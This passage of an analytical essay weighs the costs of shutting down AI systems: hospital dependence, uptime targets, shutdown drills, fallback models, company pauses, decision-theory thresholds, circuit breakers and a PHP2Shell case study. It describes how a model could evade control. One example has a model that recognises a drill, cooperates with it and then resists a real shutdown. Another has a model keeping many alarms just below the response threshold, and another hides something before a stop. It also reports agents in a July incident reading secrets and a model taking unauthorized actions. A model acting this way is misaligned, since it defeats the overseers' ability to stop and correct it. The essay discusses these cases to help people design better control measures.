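If the hospital's staff could now save only 80 patients a week without AI, a shutdown would lead to 120 deaths a week rather than 100. This loss is easy to overlook in advance because, while the AI is working, nobody sees how far skills have declined. It also lasts longer than the other losses. A developer can restart a model in hours, but a hospital may need years to retrain its doctors, and new doctors may never have learned to work without AI. This dependence can keep growing even if AI systems stop improving.

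### One day off in seven

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who also took part in the outside investigation of the July incident, argues that shutdowns don't always have to be expensive. AI companies try to keep their best models available more than 99.9% of the time. In *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice*, he argues that they could accept much less for the most dangerous uses, such as research and development by powerful AI systems. If companies shut these systems down on one randomly chosen day each week, research output would probably fall by not much more than a seventh. It might fall by less, because people could do other useful work that day.

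The title refers to the way engineers count the nines in a reliability figure, so 90% is one nine and 99.9% is three. The table shows how many false alarms a developer could have at each level if every alarm stopped the system for six hours.

| Share of time available | Downtime in a year | Six-hour stops in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99.999% | About 5 minutes | 0 |
| 99.9% | About 9 hours | 1 |
| 90% | About 37 days | 146 |
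| Six days in seven | About 52 days | 208 |

At 99.9%, a second false alarm in the same year would break the target, so the people watching the system would need to be almost certain of a real problem before they stopped it. At 90%, they could stop it nearly three times a week. They could then set their monitors to react to much weaker signs, which would catch more real problems.

The tests that OpenAI allowed to continue on 27 June were work of this kind. A day's pause would have delayed some test results and might have prevented the break-in. A company that had planned for regular interruptions would have found it easier to order the pause.

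Greenblatt also proposes shutdown drills. Software engineers sometimes switch off an old service briefly to find out who still depends on it before they remove it for good. A similar drill for an AI system would test whether the shutdown procedure works and reveal any use in which a sudden stop causes serious harm, while the developer can still switch the system back on. He would also have companies suspend some uses of a system when it encounters conditions its designers had not planned for.

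A drill tests the people and services around a system better than it tests whether the system would resist being shut down, because a model that recognised the drill could cooperate with it and then resist a real shutdown. If drills followed a fixed timetable, the model could also learn which steps the responders take and in what order. Unannounced drills would help with both problems but would be more disruptive.

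The estimate of a seventh does not account for competition. A company that pauses its research systems one day a week loses about 52 days of AI work a year. If a rival three months behind never pauses, that loss is more than half the company's lead. A company can therefore tolerate the lost output from regular downtime, but it might not be able to in a close race unless its rivals accept the same rule.

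Greenblatt's reply is also weaker outside research. Researchers can postpone an experiment by a day, but a patient who needs emergency treatment may die in that time. If an AI system balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, a failure of a few minutes could start a blackout that lasts for days. A reader who replied to Greenblatt wanted everyday AI tools to be available 99.99% or 99.999% of the time where even short interruptions are damaging, but agreed that research systems do not need this.

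Hospitals could still hold small drills. In the MIRI example, turning off the AI throughout the hospital for an hour would cause about 0.6 deaths on average. Turning it off in a tenth of the wards at a time would cause about 0.06 per drill, and extra staff on duty could reduce that further. Managers might reasonably refuse to accept even that risk every week. But a hospital that never practised would first have to work without the AI in an emergency, with every ward affected at once.

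Pausing research while keeping essential services running works only if the danger is limited to the research. A developer can pause research agents and leave a hospital's copies of the same model running if the fault lies in the research software or in the access the agents had. But if the model itself has unwanted goals, the hospital's copies have them too, and the developer would need to replace them.

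### Falling back on an older model

If a hospital loses its best AI system, the developer could send the hospital's requests to an older, weaker model that people have more reason to trust. Regulators already require hospitals to keep backup generators, and they could require AI providers to keep a substitute ready for important uses.

Suppose a company uses a new model to watch its network for attacks, and the developer learns that copies of this model may be cooperating in an attack themselves. The developer would immediately send the company's requests to the previous model, with instructions rewritten for that model. The company would put its security experts on call to make up for the weaker protection. The company and the developer would have tested these steps beforehand, and they would return to the new model only after the developer had found and fixed the fault.

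This weakens the hospital argument considerably. If the older model allows the hospital to save 180 patients a week, switching off the newer one leads to 20 more deaths a week instead of 100. A three-day stop would lead to about nine more deaths rather than 43. The number of extra deaths then depends on the difference between two generations of AI rather than between AI and no AI. It would also stop rising with each generation if the latest trusted model were never far behind the best.

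A developer can already move some work between models in a commercial product. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it announced that the older Opus 4.8 would handle some of the model's routine tasks, including coding and debugging, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026). But this arrangement followed a dispute about misuse and was not designed to replace a model that had escaped control.

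The plan has several weaknesses:

- **The older model may share the fault.** Developers often reuse data and training methods. One of OpenAI's commercial models joined in the July attack, so a longer record with customers does not guarantee that a model is safe.
- **There may be too little computing power.** The developer needs enough spare chips to run the older model for everyone who depends on it, or has to be able to switch chips over quickly. If customers all moved to a competitor at once, they could overload its service as well.
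- **The older model may be too weak.** A substitute that is good enough for writing letters may not be good enough to defend a network against an attacker with newer AI.
- **The plan goes out of date.** Customers change how they use a model, so a fallback that worked in January may fail in June unless somebody tests it again. Drills would be a good time to do this.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can keep working by returning to an older model, but it still loses much of its lead. Fallback models mainly reduce the loss of services. They protect some of the developer's revenue but do little for its competitive position and nothing to maintain human skills.

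Customers will also need their own plans for a shutdown. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) describes three bills introduced in the US Congress between July and September 2026 that are meant to make AI systems easier to control or stop, and warns that a shutdown could disrupt everyday work around the world. If a law required developers to be able to stop their models within minutes, customers would have only minutes to find a substitute. Lawmakers could reduce the harm by also requiring a tested fallback for essential services.

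### What voluntary pauses have cost and gained

AI companies have sometimes accepted these costs without being ordered to. OpenAI halted some of its training after the July incident. On 1 September, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had also halted some of its training, despite its earlier confidence in its safeguards.

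In November, Anthropic took the larger step of delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment before training began. It had also paused model launches, and it could extend the training delay if it had not made enough progress by January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

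Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan. These moves may set Anthropic back more than the six weeks, because those people will still not be building new models when the six weeks end.

Some readers doubted that the delay was much of a sacrifice. One of them, Archimedes, asked under StanislavKrym's post whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would now use its computers for the later stages of training anyway. If so, the company might have lost little by waiting. Another reader replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic gave up without knowing what its computers were doing during those weeks.

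The AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the length of the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff and existing models could keep looking for better methods to use in the next model.

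Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggested that lawmakers require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days. These rules would have a larger effect because they would apply to one model after another.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
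| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

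The estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies keep to them throughout a rapid acceleration of AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures don't independently support Lifland's.

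Critics think this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver has to stop, and that Anthropic has offered to slow to 85. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice for longer ones, but thinks the world needs many years of slower progress to make the risk very small.

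Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's two to three days can both be right, because the first describes the commercial cost to Anthropic and the second describes the delay in reaching dangerous capabilities. A competitor may release a better model during the six weeks and win customers, even if the pause barely delays those capabilities. Since delay was not the main purpose, the pause would be useful even without any delay if Anthropic used the time to protect the model's weights, which would give thieves less chance of creating a rogue copy.

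Waymo's driverless cars were easier to restrict because their passengers had alternatives. On 11 November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune reported in November. Its cars kept driving on city streets, and passengers could take a slower route or travel with a human driver, so the restrictions did not have to strand anyone.

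Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. If that advantage also applies on freeways, the pause put some passengers at higher risk of injury by moving them to human drivers. This is a milder form of the hospital argument, since taking away a safer system is a loss. California and Waymo accepted that loss within days, without any wider agreement about the dangers of AI. Their decision was much easier because people who know how to drive are still easy to find almost everywhere in the country.

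## When stopping is worth its price

California and Waymo gave up freeway rides to avoid crashes that might never have happened. Anyone who stops an AI system on uncertain evidence makes a similar trade, accepting a sure loss for a benefit that depends on whether the danger is real. A simple rule from decision theory shows how strong the evidence has to be to justify stopping. It also helps explain why sensible people might stop too late.

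### How much evidence is enough

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that people avoid by stopping now, and *C* the shutdown cost. Stopping costs *C* whether or not the alarm is real. Carrying on costs *L* if it is real and nothing if it is false, so the expected cost of carrying on is *p* × *L*. People who want the lower expected cost should stop when:

*p × L > C*

This is the same as stopping when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If *C* is $1 billion and *L* is $100 billion, the threshold is 1%. Officials who stopped at that threshold would order 99 needless shutdowns for every necessary one. The 100 shutdowns would cost $100 billion, the same amount the necessary one would save. If *C* rises tenfold to $10 billion, the threshold becomes 10%, and officials can accept only nine false alarms for each true one.

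*L* includes only the harm that a shutdown would prevent. If a rogue system could do $100 billion of damage but a shutdown has only a 40% chance of working, *L* is $40 billion and the threshold rises to 2.5%. As copies of the system spread, a shutdown prevents less harm, so the threshold goes up. If officials wait long enough, a shutdown that would have been justified earlier may no longer be justified.

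Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if real incidents are rare. Suppose a harmful process is under way on one day in 1,000, and a monitor raises an alarm on 90% of those days and on 1% of the others. In 100,000 days it would raise 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so *p* is about 8%. A developer with a threshold of 1% should stop at every alarm, but one with a threshold of 10% should stop only if investigators find more evidence.

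### Waiting for better evidence

People can often investigate before they decide. Suppose one more day would settle whether the alarm is real, and let *D* be the extra harm that a real process would do in that day. Stopping now costs *C*. Waiting costs *D* + *C* if the alarm is real, because people still have to stop, and nothing if it is false. Waiting is cheaper when:

*p × D < (1 − p) × C*

The left side is the expected harm from the delay, and the right side is the expected saving from avoiding a needless shutdown. If *p* is 5% and *C* is $1 billion, waiting is better than stopping at once if *D* is below $19 billion. If *L* is $100 billion, stopping immediately would be much better than never stopping. But if the process would do only $2 billion of harm in a day, the expected cost of waiting is $150 million, compared with $1 billion for stopping at once.

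An investigation may also fail to settle anything. If a day of investigation has only a 10% chance of producing an answer, and officials would stop at the end of it if they had none, the limit on *D* falls from $19 billion to $1.9 billion. Investigators tend to be optimistic about how soon they will know, so they could keep adding days that each seem reasonable until the response window runs out.

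Officials can also pause the system while they investigate. If a one-day pause costs $50 million, replacing $1 billion with $50 million in the same comparison gives a limit of $950 million. If a real process would do more damage than that in a day, it is worth pausing at once, even when it is too early to order a full shutdown. A short pause is often the best response to a weak alarm, provided that operators can restart the system quickly and the pause does no lasting damage.

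### Choices that people cannot undo

If a real process might pass the point of no return during the day, *D* includes the risk of losing everything that a stop could have saved. In the example, waiting is no longer worthwhile once that risk reaches about 19%. If *L* were $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, that threshold would be about 0.19%. Nobody investigating an unfamiliar AI system could reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% chance. With so much at stake, officials would need a positive reason to think they had time, such as knowing that the system ran only on machines with no outside connection.

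The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed choices like this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They compared developing wild land now with waiting until people know more about its value. Waiting keeps both choices open, because a developer can build later but nobody can bring back the wilderness. They showed that this flexibility has a value of its own, even for someone indifferent to risk. Economists call it quasi-option value.

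Suppose there is a 1% chance that an alarm about an AI system is real, *L* is $100 billion and a full shutdown costs $2 billion. The expected loss from carrying on is $1 billion, so a full shutdown isn't worth it. But suppose a one-day pause would cost $100 million, reveal whether the alarm is real and keep the process from passing the point of no return in the meantime. If the alarm proved real, officials would then pay the other $1.9 billion for a full shutdown. The expected cost of this plan is $119 million ($100 million plus 1% of $1.9 billion), so they should order the pause.

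Quasi-option value favours stopping only if a stop is easier to undo than the harm it is meant to prevent. The economist Charles Kolstad pointed out in the 1990s that climate policy involves irreversibility on both sides, because greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and nobody can recover money spent on equipment for cutting emissions. A shutdown can also do permanent harm, for instance if patients die or a careful developer loses its lead for good. The argument is therefore strong for pausing a research test for a few hours but weak for cutting off a continent's electricity.

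Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) raises the harder problem that *L* may have no sensible upper limit. Nobody has enough data to rule out extreme disasters, so their probability may fall more slowly than their severity rises. Suppose a loss of $100 billion has a probability of 1%, and each loss ten times larger is half as likely. The expected losses are then $1 billion, $5 billion, $25 billion and so on without end. If *L* is unlimited, the threshold is zero, so even the weakest alarm would justify any shutdown.

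William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's result depends on special assumptions, including that society would pay an unlimited amount to remove even a minute chance of extinction. People do not behave that way about other dangers, such as asteroids. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck added in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that people face several possible catastrophes at once. Measures that would each be worthwhile alone may not all be worthwhile together, because each one uses up money that the others need. These replies seem right about AI shutdowns too, especially since a drastic shutdown carries extreme risks of its own. For example, if other governments mistook an electromagnetic pulse for the start of a nuclear war, their response could be as deadly as the AI threat.

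The threshold can be very low even when the numbers are finite. Suppose that shutting down power over wide areas would kill 100 million people, and that a rogue AI would otherwise kill all eight billion. Counting only lives, the threshold is 1.25%. Gruetzemacher would still require "extremely high-confidence verification" and approval at the highest political level before any such measure. Part of the reason for the higher standard is doubt that the shutdown would work. If its chance of success were 5%, the threshold would be 25%. Many people would also think it wrong to kill 100 million people on a suspicion, even if doing so lowered the expected death toll. And nobody can check an estimate of 1.25% for an event that has never happened, so a small error in it could lead officials to cause those deaths for nothing.

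### Why a company may wait too long

A company deciding whether to stop its own system will normally compare the costs it would bear itself. In the original example, *C* is $1 billion, *L* is $100 billion and the right threshold is 1%. If the company pays the full shutdown cost but would bear only 5% of the loss, it compares $1 billion with $5 billion, and its threshold is 20%. At any probability between 1% and 20%, it would keep running a system it ought to stop. At 10%, the expected harm is $10 billion, but only $500 million falls on the company.

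The company's share might be this small simply because a company worth $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion in any disaster. The worse the disaster, the further the company's threshold is above the right one. If *L* rose to $1 trillion, the right threshold would fall to 0.1%, while the company's would stay at 20%.

The company also counts some costs that are not losses to society. If $600 million of its $1 billion consists of profits on customers who move to an equally good competitor, the competitor gains what the company loses. Society's cost is then only $400 million, and the right threshold is 0.4%. (This holds only if the competitor is at least as careful, for the reasons behind the dispute over unilateral pauses.)

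The distortion can shrink or reverse if customers bear most of the shutdown cost, because it depends on the company's share of *C* relative to its share of *L*. A company that bore 5% of each would have the right threshold, 1%. One that bore 1% of *C* and 5% of *L* would have a threshold of 0.2%, and would interrupt its customers too readily.

Governments could lower the company's threshold by making it bear more of the loss from a disaster or less of the cost of a shutdown. If courts made the company pay half of the loss, its threshold would fall from 20% to 2%, but this would not work for losses beyond its assets or for a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. A public fund that repaid 95% of the cost of any shutdown following an honest alarm would bring the threshold back to 1%, without a disaster having to happen first. The fund would need auditors, because a company might claim for interruptions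 it had planned anyway.

Individual employees face a similar imbalance. An engineer who stops an important test unnecessarily has to explain it to annoyed colleagues, while one who prevents a disaster may never find out, because a disaster that didn't happen leaves little evidence. Clear rules help because an engineer who follows them is less likely to be blamed. OpenAI says it is clarifying when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

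### When stopping is cheapest

Stopping a new system costs little because it has few users, but its short record gives people little evidence that they should stop it. Later they may have more evidence, but stopping costs more. David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The invented figures below show how it could prevent a shutdown altogether, with *L* fixed at $100 billion.

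| Time since launch | Shutdown cost | Threshold | Probability that the system is dangerous, on the evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.1 billion | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1 year | $1 billion | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2 years | $10 billion | 10% | 5% |
| 3 years | $100 billion | 100% | 50% |

The evidence never reaches more than half the strength the rule requires for a shutdown. After three years there is an even chance that the system is dangerous, but officials following the rule would still leave it running. Stopping it in the first month would have cost a thousandth as much as stopping it after three years.

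The trap is weaker if *L* grows too. A more capable and more widely used system can usually do more damage. If *L* grew as fast as *C*, the threshold would stay at 0.1% and officials would stop the system within the first year.

Officials can avoid part of the trap by taking into account what they expect to learn. Suppose an official in the first month thinks there is a 40% chance that, by the third year, the evidence will put the probability that the system is dangerous at 50%. The official's current estimate of that probability must then be at least 20%, which is 200 times the threshold. An official who says "I expect we'll find something, but we have no proof yet" therefore has enough reason to stop. People fall into the trap mainly when they treat the evidence they can document as if it were their best estimate.

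Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can still correct after they discover a mistake. For AI, that means limiting the growth of *C*, for example with tested fallback models and shutdown drills that would make an ordinary stop less disruptive. A regulator could also require stronger evidence of safety as dependence grows, so that a developer would have to show that the danger was small before hospitals adopted its system.

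These remedies assume that the evidence eventually accumulates. An AI system that was working against its overseers, and knew roughly how much evidence would make them stop it, could try to keep every sign of misbehaviour just below that level. It might take many small risks instead of one large one. For example, 20 alarms about copies of the same model might each have a 0.9% chance of being real. Staff who act only on alarms with at least a 1% chance of being real would dismiss them all. But if the alarms are independent, the chance that at least one is real is about 17%, and a single shutdown of the model would deal with all of them.

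Someone therefore has to look at dismissed alarms together. The pooled figure would be too high if one faulty monitor had caused all 20 alarms, but an investigator could check for that. Developers could also keep the exact threshold secret, or stop systems at random times, as Greenblatt's proposal of one day off in seven would do. A system cannot avoid a random stop by behaving well. It might survive the stop by hiding something elsewhere beforehand, but that would give monitors another chance to catch it.

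### Stops that need no decision

A circuit breaker applies a threshold automatically. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again at 13%. At 20%, they close for the day. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown (a SCRAM) inserts control rods into the core within seconds. Engineers or regulators have already decided which readings justify stopping, so nobody has to estimate *p* during the emergency.

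A developer can compare an automatic stop with a human decision by adding up the costs of each over a year. Suppose there is one real incident a year, which does $20 million of harm an hour, and people take six hours to decide to stop the system. An automatic stop would prevent $120 million of harm. If it also triggered falsely 50 times a year, at $1 million each time, the false stops would cost $50 million, and the developer should install it. At $5 million each, they would cost $250 million, which is more than the harm prevented, so the developer should leave the decision to people.

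The benefit also depends on the monitor that triggers the stop. If it missed half of real incidents, as Anthropic's monitoring missed half of the simulated attacks in its tests, the expected benefit would fall to $60 million. An adversary could reduce the benefit further. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has fixed, according to Axios.

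Accidents do not adapt to the threshold in this way, which is one reason Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for them. In his proposal, a company could limit how many decisions its agents make per minute, a country could prepare to divide its networks, and governments could agree in advance on simultaneous shutdowns across borders. He thinks developers and regulators could start installing circuit breakers now without much political difficulty, because markets, reactors and power grids already use them.

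His ladder of measures against adversaries borrows from Cold War nuclear strategy, and each more drastic step needs approval from a higher authority. This makes a catastrophic false alarm less likely, but every approval takes time. If the second step needs a minister's approval and the third a head of government's, a system that spreads within hours could do so before they respond. The delay would be shorter if these officials agreed beforehand on the evidence they would need and named deputies who could act for them at night.

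Gruetzemacher allows an exception for the most drastic measures. If a loss of control had already damaged people's ability to respond, an automatic stop triggered only at an extreme threshold might be their last chance. He suggests that infrastructure operators might need orders to shut down by default if they could not reach anyone in charge. An ordinary communications failure could then cause a disastrous shutdown, so operators would also need an independent sign of an attack before acting.

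The history of nuclear warning systems is a reason for caution about automatic responses of this kind. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. A person can use background knowledge that no designer thought to include, and this is worth a delay of several minutes when a mistaken response could kill millions.

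### What false triggers do

The direct cost of a false trigger may be very small. Pausing a test that uses 10,000 chips for four hours, at $2 per chip per hour, wastes $80,000. If the pause might prevent $100 million in harm, the threshold for stopping is a 0.08% chance of that harm, and the company can accept more than 1,000 false alarms for each true one.

A false trigger can also make an emergency worse. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted share trading after a fall of 5% and closed the market after a fall of 7%. Traders who feared being trapped may have hurried to sell before the next halt. On 7 January the market closed for the day after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended the system that night, four days after it began. In the 2003 North American blackout, automatic devices helped spread the failure by disconnecting power lines that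 were overloaded but undamaged. Similarly, if a breaker shut off one AI service, millions of requests could move to another and overload it.

Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to "fail safe", so that a system disconnects if its breaker stops working properly. That is sensible for a research cluster, but in a hospital or on a power grid, disconnection may be the more dangerous outcome, and an attacker could cause it just by damaging the breaker. For essential services, the breaker would need to switch to a trusted substitute.

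After repeated false alarms, staff may also learn to ignore them, or disable a breaker that keeps interrupting their work. If 99 false alarms leave staff only half as likely to obey the real one, a policy that looked worthwhile at a threshold of 1% saves only half as much as expected, and the threshold should have been 2%. An automatic stop doesn't depend on staff obeying the alarm, but someone can still switch it off.

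Stopping the system may not stop the harm, either. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the fuel kept giving off heat, and three cores melted after the tsunami disabled their cooling. Similarly, an AI agent may have started a program elsewhere that keeps running after the agent's breaker triggers, so responders should not treat a successful stop as the end of the incident.

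OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts is a compromise between a human decision and an automatic stop. People still decide, but OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. When on-call staff advised on 27 June that the tests need not stop, the tests continued by default, whereas under the new rule the default should be a pause.

This is a good rule for research, where pauses do little harm. If responders had paused the tests 30 minutes after the alert on 19 July, the pause would have come more than two hours before the agents read 956 secrets on OpenAI's network. But that alert was about unusual use of credentials, and staff might not have classed it as one of the most severe. Tired responders could also decide too easily that an alert is false. OpenAI could reduce that danger by requiring responders to record their reasons and having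 another person review those reasons, particularly when several alerts concern the same model.

A 30-minute limit could be too long for an attack that finishes in ten minutes and too short for a service on which lives depend. OpenAI is working towards responses that vary with severity, which would let it set a different limit for each kind of activity. Under the formula for waiting, the limit should be shorter when a process that does need stopping would do more harm per minute, and longer when a needless stop would do more harm.

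### The PHP shutdowns of October 2026

In October 2026, organisations around the world had to decide whether a shutdown was worth the cost before they knew if an attack would succeed. Researchers using AI had found two flaws in PHP, a programming language used on the servers of a large share of the world's websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Each had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). No AI system was out of control, but organisations would face the same kind of decision if one were.

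Before PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an alert, *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, advising organisations to consider taking systems offline if they could not fix them immediately. By the next day, 32 British government services were offline and four were partly unavailable, mostly as a precaution, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026). France's interior ministry put all its websites into maintenance, and Finland's state IT provider took public services offline. McElroy's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026) reports that the BBC also rushed to protect its services. TVP World's *Hacking attempts surge as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) describes emergency shutdowns of banking, airline, rail and tax services.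 The BBC's technology editor, quoted in Slashdot's *Zoe Kleinman* (2026), had never seen "such a dramatic, public and global response" to a cyber event that had not yet happened.

Security researchers saw the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the fixes, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by early the next day. But officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen none succeed, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to be much faster.

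The rule gives different answers for different sites. Suppose a local council would lose $10,000 by closing its website for a day and $2 million from a break-in. Its threshold is 0.5%. One security startup had built a working attack in less than a day, so a council that could not install the fix had good reason to put the risk above that. A bank that would lose $20 million by closing for a day and $500 million from a break-in has a threshold of 4%. Its decision is much closer, and it should first look for a cheaper way to protect itself.

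The NCSC advised organisations to install the fix if they could, apply temporary protection if they could not, and consider going offline only if neither was possible in time. *C* was therefore the cost of being offline for the few hours or days the repair took. The websites of Britain's budget watchdog and two councils went offline but were back by early Thursday afternoon, the day after the fixes came out. The prime minister's office said no large public-facing services had been affected.

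Waiting for better evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence can arrive before the harm does. For an unprotected site, waiting even a day would have been risky, because the clearest evidence that an attack worked would have been a wave of successful break-ins, and that site might have been among the first broken into.

The mass attack did not come in the first days. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) found that 1,187 internet addresses had sent attack requests to its network by 25 October, but no public attack yet worked reliably on a standard PHP setup. By 26 October, a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, another security company had to retract a statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws.

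Some of the confusion came from the word "exploited". Amazon's cloud business described the flaws as widely exploited while government agencies were reporting no successful break-ins. One security executive, quoted by SC Media UK, distinguished between a large number of attempts, an attack that works on one particular server, and an attack that works on many different servers. Officials who estimate *p* need to know which of these an alarm refers to.

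The danger continued after October. The security company Trail of Bits had developed but not released an attack that, according to its chief executive, worked on standard servers under normal conditions. On 4 November, Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described a PHP2Shell attack that "ravages servers". A month later, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

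The first week was quiet, but the shutdowns were still reasonable on the evidence people had. If a council closes its website whenever the risk passes 0.5%, up to 199 out of 200 closures will turn out to be unnecessary. The precautions may also have prevented some break-ins. CrowdSec's filter was in place almost four hours before the fix came out, and the NCSC had helped security companies prepare their own protections in advance. But the flaws were also hard to exploit on ordinary servers, which probably did more than the closures to keep break-ins rare in those first days, so many of the closures may have prevented little.

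Each organisation decided for itself whether to close, and bore much of the cost of closing and much of the risk of staying open. The level of risk at which a company would close was therefore fairly near the level at which society would want it to, though customers would have shared the harm from stolen data. A fix was available on the day of the announcement, so most owners knew what they had to do to reopen. The developer of a misaligned AI model would be deciding for millions of customers, and might have to switch the model off without knowing how long the repair would take.
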